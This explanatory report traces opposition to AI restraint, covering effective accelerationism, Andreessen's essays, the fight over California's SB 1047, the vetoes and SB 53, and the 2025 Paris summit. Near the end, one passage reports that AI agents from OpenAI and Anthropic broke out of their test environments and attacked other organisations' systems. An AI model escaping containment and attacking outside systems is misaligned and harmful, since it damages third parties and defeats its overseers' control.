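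Effective accelerationists called their opponents "doomers" and "decels". A doomer expects AI to end in catastrophe. A decel, short for decelerationist, is anyone who would slow technology down, which can include a campaigner for a worldwide ban, an official drafting a reporting rule and a cautious manager at a large company. Yet according to The New Atlantis, the movement's founders, Verdon and bayeslord, both repeatedly said they supported work on making AI reliable, and bayeslord complained about people who claimed otherwise. He also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

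The musician Grimes warned the founders in March 2023 that their manner might backfire, because they were "freaking people out" and causing non-profits to panic and press for regulation. Later that year the columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), predicted that so much contempt would turn people against the politics of growth. Neither offered evidence that this had already happened, but both expected accelerationists to provoke opposition to their own cause, as earlier warnings had predicted AI safety advocates would.

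Andreessen (2023) gave the movement a much larger audience with "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He described fear of AI as a moral panic of the kind that greets every new technology. As SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, he divided those spreading it into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who exploit it for gain. The terms come from Prohibition, when both groups wanted the sale of alcohol banned. By Bootleggers he meant chief executives who would welcome regulation that kept out smaller competitors.

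Marc Andreessen gave a political reason for writing "Why AI will save the world". He said a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In this case, an opponent of restraint did say that other people's alarm had made him speak up.

Andreessen's essay is hard to reconcile with Verdon's philosophy. Andreessen insisted that AI is a tool that people own and control "like any other technology", and dismissed the idea that it might spring to life. Verdon hoped that consciousness would one day move into machines. His cosmic purpose therefore depended on a possibility that Andreessen had to rule out to reassure his readers. The two could work together because they agreed that governments should do very little.

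In October Andreessen moved closer to the founders' style with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which ran to 5,200 words in 15 parts and used the phrase "We believe" 113 times, by Fortune's (2023) count. He named Beff Jezos among the movement's patron saints. He also listed its enemies, which he said were bad ideas and not bad people. They included existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, risk management, and trust and safety, the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms.

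Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the passage about the deaths AI could prevent would have made a powerful case if he had stopped there. This is surely right for undecided readers, because few people think risk management is an enemy of life. But a manifesto can also recruit people who are already annoyed, and a long list of enemies helps with that. Andreessen's list presented people worried about AI as part of the same problem as the corporate diversity reports and content moderation that some readers already resented.

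### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both lost their seats.

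Many people saw this as a battle between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up, a framing that Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* attributes to the media. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. The episode gave accelerationists an ideal story of a few unelected worriers nearly destroying the most successful company in the field. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream at this point.

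The crisis helped e/acc because of what people thought it was about, but that story fits the facts poorly. Altman had signed the extinction statement in May and had asked the US Senate for regulation. The executive who briefly replaced him said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to his removal. Readers may want to discount the review somewhat because OpenAI commissioned it, but it matches what the directors said at the time.

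### Who belonged

On 1 December Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind Beff Jezos, and he began speaking under his own name. That month the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", an attitude towards AI that had begun as a joke on Twitter.

It is unclear how many accelerationists there were, because nobody kept a membership list and anyone could add "e/acc" to a display name. The early online discussions drew between five and twenty people, often at three or four in the morning. Studio Dirt, which notes that e/acc describes itself as leaderless, reports that the Beff Jezos account had 67,100 followers by December 2023, but followers include critics, journalists and the curious. Those who added the label to their names included Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, and several founders of software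 companies. Their support is little evidence of how many engineers agreed with them.

The movement's politics are almost as uncertain. The New Atlantis describes an informal Twitter poll in which adherents split about evenly between left and right. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes his post with some amusement, since followers of the older accelerationism had already dismissed e/acc as centrist. An adherent writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* saw a radically libertarian slant and compared e/acc to the extropian mailing lists of earlier decades. Part of this opposition predates the name e/acc, since the website that attacked Joy's essay on relinquishment in 2000 came from the same extropian circle.

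In 2023, e/acc met at most half of the sociologists' definition of a counter-movement. It formed against an existing movement and answered it point by point, but it made hardly any demands on the state beyond being left alone, and it had nobody whose job was to press them.

### One dial

Even people who are not extremists, and who support testing aircraft and medicines, can regard a narrow rule for AI as an attack on progress in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long surveys of AI news, proposed an explanation in his June 2023 essay "The Dial of Progress". Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen had both just published replies to warnings about AI, and Mowshowitz thought their arguments were far weaker than the ones they were capable of making.

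He suggested that they believed society has, in effect, a single dial that sets how easy it is to build anything, including houses, power stations, medicines and AI. The best policy would turn the dial up almost everywhere and make a careful exception for technologies that might kill everyone. People who believe in the dial think politics cannot manage this. They expect the exception to grow, favour established companies and miss the real danger, while the fear that justified it spreads to other fields. To them, any talk of extinction therefore turns the dial the wrong way, even if it is true, and any argument against it is acceptable.

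Accelerationists tend to have nuclear power in mind as their example. Grace listed it among the technologies that societies had successfully slowed down, but accelerationists see it as the main warning, because rules and fears that began with real hazards left the world burning coal for decades.

Mowshowitz partly agreed. He said he would turn the dial all the way up on nearly everything, and that the world is closer to having one dial than he would like. But he thought nuance was possible if enough people insisted on it. During the covid pandemic, the public mostly argued over whether to have more restrictions or fewer, yet rules on masks and outdoor activities became more sensible because some people kept asking what each measure achieved. He proposed that people worried about extinction campaign for growth in housing, energy and medicine, and that advocates of growth in return stop using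 arguments they knew to be bad.

His theory attributes to Andreessen a strategy that Andreessen never professed, and there are simpler explanations. Andreessen may have meant what he wrote, and he also runs a firm that invests in AI companies. Nor did he oppose restraint consistently, since in 2022 he and his wife had objected to plans for apartment buildings in their own wealthy town. The theory explains the wider audience better. Someone who has watched environmental reviews delay solar farms can reasonably suspect that a small AI rule will expand.

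### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agreed with the accelerationists in "My techno-optimism", published on 27 November 2023, that technology had made life vastly better and that delaying it did great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at about 10 per cent. He proposed an alternative called "d/acc", in which the d stands mainly for defensive, and also for decentralised and democratic.

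Buterin proposed speeding up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Better ventilation and faster vaccines make a released virus less dangerous, whoever released it. Software with mathematical proofs of correctness is harder to break into. If such defences were strong enough, many people could safely have powerful tools, and nobody would need to build the world authority that bayeslord feared. Buterin accepted the accelerationists' distrust of central control, but he did not think markets alone would produce the right technologies.

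One difficulty with d/acc is that the same tool can often be used for both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first. It is also hard to say what would count as a defence against a machine much cleverer than its makers. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin conceded that defensive technology might come too late if superintelligence was only a few years away. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission each week. Although d/acc began as a milder form of e/acc, this emergency measure is far more drastic than anything in the pause letter.

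### Influence on policy

Little legislation can be attributed to e/acc itself. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* criticises over-regulation without naming a bill or an agency. The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group sympathetic to the movement, opened in Washington in 2024, but it was tiny compared with the companies that lobby there.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's AI safety bill in 2024, and Andreessen gave large sums to political causes. He had already reached his conclusions when he found in e/acc a younger group that shared them. In an essay of April 2020, two years before the first e/acc post, he had complained about America's failure to build. In the discussion with the founders, he called himself an accelerationist but said he wasn't sure he was "a full effective accelerationist".

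Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, argues that e/acc and effective altruism put only a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses. This is plausible for the investors, whose lobbying needed money and lawyers and would have made as much sense without Fisher's theorem. Verdon's motives are harder to judge, because he was starting Extropic at about the time he wrote the *Notes*, so his beliefs and his business interests favoured the same position. The language probably helped make opposition to AI rules feel like a cause to engineers who would never have joined a trade association, but nobody has measured how many it influenced.

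After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, some technology executives celebrated in e/acc's terms, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, used the name itself. The movement was now close to power, and Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accused it of subordinating human dignity to a technology it called inevitable. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the accelerationists badly damaged their own cause by allying with Trump. In 2026 e/acc still has no party or membership, and it matters mainly as a vocabulary that its opponents can use too.

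## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Effective accelerationists had made hardly any demands on government, partly because no American government had threatened to do much about AI. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which gave them and the industry something specific to oppose. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

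### What the final bill required

Both sides often argued about outdated versions of the bill. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. The bill would not have applied to a start-up that spent $20 million training a model from scratch, however capable the model was.

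The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime. Developers had to do the following:

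- Before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed.
- Before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add reasonable safeguards.
- Every year from 2026, hire an outside auditor and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance.
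- Report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The strictest rule barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause critical harm or materially help someone else cause it. This went further than requiring testing and disclosure, since a court could find that a company should not have released its model. It was not a licensing requirement, because no official had to approve a model first.

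The attorney general would enforce these requirements in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also claim damages, or ask a judge to stop a violation before it hurt anyone.

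The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model, and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's detailed rules.

### What the amendments removed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The early bill had no cost threshold and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as those, so it could have applied to much cheaper models as methods improved. In June Wiener added the $100 million threshold and narrowed the shutdown requirement.

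The August amendments removed much more. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and left the smaller board in its place. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could now seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also replaced criminal penalties with civil ones, as The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reported.

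Several of these changes came from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July it had told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible if poor precautions led to a catastrophe, instead of prescribing precautions in advance. Wiener accepted many of its requests but not all, and kept the duties to plan, test and hire auditors. The industry had therefore won a weaker bill before it reached the governor.

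### How the opposition formed

The state Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. Trade associations had opposed it from early on, but the loudest opponents came out against it over the next three months.

Y Combinator, Garry Tan's investment firm, organised a letter in June that more than a hundred start-ups signed. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had published his techno-optimist manifesto the autumn before, wrote to Wiener and backed a website that helped people send objections to legislators. It also hired the firm of Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom. Meta and Google sent letters of opposition in June too. Meta was partly concerned about its own business strategy, since it released its Llama models for anyone to download and change.

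In August the campaign gained people whom Democrats found harder to ignore. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs, so she may have had an interest in the outcome, but many academics without such ties made similar arguments. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener with detailed objections. She and seven other California Democrats in Congress then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill a day later, citing Li.

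OpenAI did not come out against SB 1047 until 21 August, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon argued that Congress should set rules for the most serious risks. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill in his letter.

The campaign against SB 1047 was the first time that opponents of AI restraint had worked together against one measure. Investors supplied money, start-ups signed letters and respected academics argued against the bill. It looks more like a counter-movement than e/acc did in 2023. But the campaign reached few ordinary voters, and its members wanted different things. Li wanted more public money for academic research, Lofgren and OpenAI preferred federal rules, and Andreessen disliked most rules.

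### The supporters, and Anthropic in between

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Elon Musk, although he ran an AI company, said in late August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI laboratories, including people from companies that opposed the bill, asked Newsom to sign it. Hollywood actors and their union also wrote in favour of it.

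The sponsors also claimed public support, and Economic Security California Action titled its response to the veto *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Polls conducted for supporters found large majorities in favour of the bill, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill quite differently, found the opposite. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so the results reflect the wording of the polls more than settled opinion.

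Anthropic's final position was qualified. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. He said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain and did not formally endorse it. The letter helped Wiener by showing that a company the bill would regulate thought it could comply, though stronger support would have given Newsom more reason to sign.

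### Could developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. The claim came from a clause in earlier versions of the bill that required developers to certify certain facts to the state under penalty of perjury.

Perjury means stating something under oath that one knows to be false, so an executive who lied to the state about the company's safety tests could have faced prosecution, but not an engineer who honestly failed to predict a misuse. Wiener made this point in a public reply on 1 July, in which he accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of spreading inaccurate claims.

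The claim was wrong in the form that frightened people, though it had a small basis until Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. Of everything said against SB 1047, it comes closest to the campaign of manufactured doubt that Seth Baum had foreseen, but it misrepresented a legal penalty rather than the science of AI risk.

### Harm to open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy or alter the model. Li argued that people would hesitate to build on a model if its original developer had to be able to switch it off. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models, because no company could guarantee what strangers would do with them.

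Li's worry does not apply to the final text, which limits the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". Nobody would have had to disable a copy on someone else's computer. The bill would also have covered few open models at first. By Meta's figures, the largest Llama model released in July 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold.

Meta's argument is better. The bill would have required developers to test for what could happen if someone modified a model, for instance by removing its safeguards. A company that has published its model's weights cannot correct a mistake after release, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The rule would therefore have been harder for open models to meet as they grew more powerful. Supporters could reply that the extra difficulty reflects extra risk. That seems right for a model that could help to make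 a biological weapon, but it means the bill was not neutral between open and closed models, although its defenders sometimes implied that it was.

### Liability for what others do

SB 1047 was narrower than critics suggested when they compared it to punishing the maker of an engine for a driver's crime. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. Anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning a model would have become a developer with their own duties.

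The bill's critics were right that a company could be liable for a crime someone else committed with its model. This was deliberate, because victims are unlikely to recover damages from terrorists. Wiener argued that ordinary negligence law already allowed people to sue over harm a company should have foreseen. If so, the bill would have added less liability than its opponents feared, and would mainly have let developers know in advance which precautions a court would consider.

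The clause on modified copies was also badly written. It seemed to make the original developer responsible for copies that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million, but read literally, it covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. A court would have had to decide whether the legislature meant to exclude most of the copies that people make.

### Rules for speculative risks

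Lofgren and her colleagues complained that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fake sexual images. They also doubted that anyone knew how to test for catastrophic risks, since the federal government was still developing its guidance.

The complaint about priorities is weak, because California's legislature also sent Newsom several bills on those other harms in the same session. The doubt about testing is more serious. If nobody knows which tests are adequate, a developer cannot tell whether a court will later consider its tests reasonable, and an auditor would have had the same problem.

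Wiener answered that the bill wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported. Some of them had backed safety testing at the Bletchley summit. A company that advertises its safety tests can't reasonably tell legislators that such tests are impossible, though it can sincerely promise to do its best at something nobody fully understands and still object to penalties if it falls short.

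### Companies leaving the state

The warning that companies would leave California is the easiest to check against the bill's text, which defines a developer by the model it trains, regardless of where the company has its offices. Wiener said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

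Politicians may take such a threat seriously anyway. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a state can lose jobs and tax revenue even when a company leaves out of irritation. Technology companies made the same threat over other bills the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don’t* (2025), and activists thought it had worked.

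### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, although it was stricter then. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

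In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

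Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also said that a law for California alone might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI had argued nearly the opposite.

Newsom's point about size is a fair criticism of any computing threshold, but it calls for a broader law, which would have alarmed start-ups much more. His point about where a model is used suits a different kind of AI rule, because it matters a great deal whether the user is a hiring department or a video game. The setting matters much less when the danger is that someone will ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener's complaint that the governor had faulted the bill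 both for doing too little and for going too far.

### Did the opposition defeat the bill?

*Governor Newsom Signs (and Vetoes) Major California AI Legislation*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, called the veto a big win for the companies, politicians and academics who had lobbied for it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill was sweeping and lacked a sound analytical basis. On that reading, he accepted the bill's aim but disliked its design.

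Newsom's remarks at a technology conference in San Francisco, twelve days before the veto, are some evidence that the campaign influenced him. He said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers, and about California's competitive position. The campaign had stressed both concerns, which are much less prominent in his veto letter. But he also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he was not simply doing whatever the industry wanted.

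SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed the next year, is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047, because it shows which parts of the earlier bill he would accept. If he objected mainly to regulating models by size, SB 53 should have covered smaller models or how companies used them. It should have kept the size thresholds and dropped the burdens on developers if the industry's objections were decisive.

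SB 53 did the latter. It uses SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenues above $500 million, so it concentrates on large companies even more than the earlier bill did. However, it doesn't require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reported that Wiener had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support.

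Newsom's change of mind about thresholds is defensible, since the experts he had asked to study the question thought computing power a reasonable first filter if combined with other measures. The loss of the audits is harder to defend that way. A draft of SB 53 had required audits in order to follow the same experts' recommendation on outside assessment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

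The governor would probably have signed something like SB 1047 if fewer powerful people had objected, though no one outside his office knows how he weighed the letters and calls. But the campaign never persuaded him that the state should leave catastrophic risk alone, and he soon had experts working on a replacement.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li to help lead the expert group, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had been one of the bill's most prominent opponents, so its supporters might have expected the report to play down the risks.

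According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group's June 2025 report said that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly since the veto and that the consequences of doing nothing could be extremely severe. It cited evidence that AI could help people obtain nuclear-grade uranium, and that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on one test. Opponents of the bill had called such risks speculative nine months earlier. Li had never denied that AI could be dangerous, and her part in the report supports her claim that she had objected to a particular bill.

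Wiener built SB 53 around the disclosure measures in the report. In August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom with a proposal, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, that the state treat a company as compliant if it followed certain federal or European arrangements. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

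| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | 50 or more deaths, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow |
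| Ban on release | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on customers of large clusters | Yes | No |
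| CalCompute | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded |

SB 53 required developers to publish their plans and allowed penalties for ignoring them, which was more than any other American state required at the time. But a company could write a weak plan, follow it and break no law. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered the penalties relatively weak. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

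Two weeks later Newsom vetoed a bill to keep certain companion chatbots away from children. Technology groups had campaigned against it, and the veto showed that they could still stop even a child safety bill in Sacramento.

### Auditors, and the return of the kill switch

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that Wiener, by then running for Congress, said audits might return under the next governor. They partly returned while Newsom was still in office. On 9 September 2026 he signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

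Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029 and meet independence rules. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher, voluntary status. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the court may consider that the company had an audit, but the audit does not settle the case.

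This addresses a real weakness of SB 1047, which would have required audits from 2026, when there was hardly an auditing profession to do them. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had made that objection to an earlier version of AB 1405. Yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that the Chamber also opposed SB 813 unless it was amended, because it doubted that the bill's seven-member commission could set standards for so many industries. The final law gave the work to a state agency.

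The leading laboratories had moved away from the trade groups' position. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI followed on the day of the signing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported and had reconsidered because of a jump in AI capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning the concerns it had raised while the bill was pending. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* was less impressed by the endorsements. The audit law doesn't require an audit, so a company gives up little by supporting it.

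Nine days later Newsom returned to ideas from the bill he had vetoed, ordering state officials to work with outside experts on wider incident reporting, independent checks and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. SB 1047 would arguably have required reports of such incidents within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already hurt someone. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called the order a "change of tune" and attributed it to growing public alarm.

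The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further than SB 1047 in some respects. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, whereas the experts want state officials to be able to order a shutdown in an emergency if a company refuses to act. They would also have the state license auditors, cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and allow limits on using AI to design more AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

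## The Paris summit of 2025 and the change in government policy

While California argued over SB 1047 and its successor, national governments were moving away from the approach they had agreed at Bletchley. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about safety. Within four months the British and American governments had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

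The opponents of restraint may have contributed to these changes, but a government may also lose interest in safety because it wants investment or fears that China will get ahead. Officials often gave several of these reasons at once, so we need to compare what they said with what they stopped doing.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The hosts gave each summit a new title, and the agenda grew broader each time.

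| Summit | Title | Main agenda | Joint text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from frontier models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Seoul Declaration, plus a ministers' statement | 10 countries and the EU for the declaration, 27 and the EU for the statement; China signed neither |
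| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, public-interest AI, work, energy and trust | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or the UK |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Adoption, and access for poorer countries | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China |

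The firmest promise of the summit series came from companies. At Seoul, sixteen AI developers, later joined by four more, voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold.

### Macron's pitch to investors

More than a thousand people from over a hundred countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February. President Emmanuel Macron, who chaired the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used it to promote France to investors. In the speech that closed the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. He offered investors 35 sites and plenty of nuclear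 electricity, telling them that his "good friend" across the ocean liked to say "drill, baby, drill", but in France they could just "plug, baby, plug".

Macron compared the sum with recent American announcements and thought it was on the right scale for a country of France's size. OpenAI and its partners had announced up to $500 billion for their Stargate data centres in January. The American economy is about nine times as large as the French one, so France's figure was roughly twice as big relative to the size of its economy. Both figures were pledges spread over several years, which are easy to announce.

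He promised to simplify French and European rules and to "synchronize with the rest of the world", saying that Europe was too slow most of the time. He also promised to keep protecting copyright and children, and left what he called smart regulation for the leaders to discuss the next day. DW reported that he lobbied for "trustworthy AI" even as he called for less red tape. He did not mention catastrophic risk in the speech.

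Macron's motive was plainly industrial. He wanted data centres in France and urged European companies to buy from European suppliers. Nothing in the speech suggests that he thought people worried about AI were wrong, only that he needed to persuade a different audience that evening. The next day, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. That week it also withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

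### Vance's speech

In *Remarks* (2025), delivered on the second day, Vance said that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He added that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

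He told the other leaders that the loudest calls for regulation often came from companies that already dominated the market. When such a company asked for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. Andreessen had earlier made the same charge against the Bootleggers. The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits the largest recent fight badly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047.

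Much of the speech had little to do with AI safety. Vance criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful and illegal content online, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He also complained about image generators that had drawn George Washington as black, and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. These complaints were about trade and free speech, and a European government could have addressed them all and still required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

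He was also thinking about China, though he did not name it. He warned that a country which bought cheap technology from authoritarian regimes would be "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". DW connected this with DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose free reasoning model had helped to cut the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia by 17 per cent the month before. Vance's examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, so DeepSeek may not have been the main target. But he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". That promise is hard to reconcile with dismissing worry about such capabilities as hand-wringing, unless the danger lies only in who owns them.

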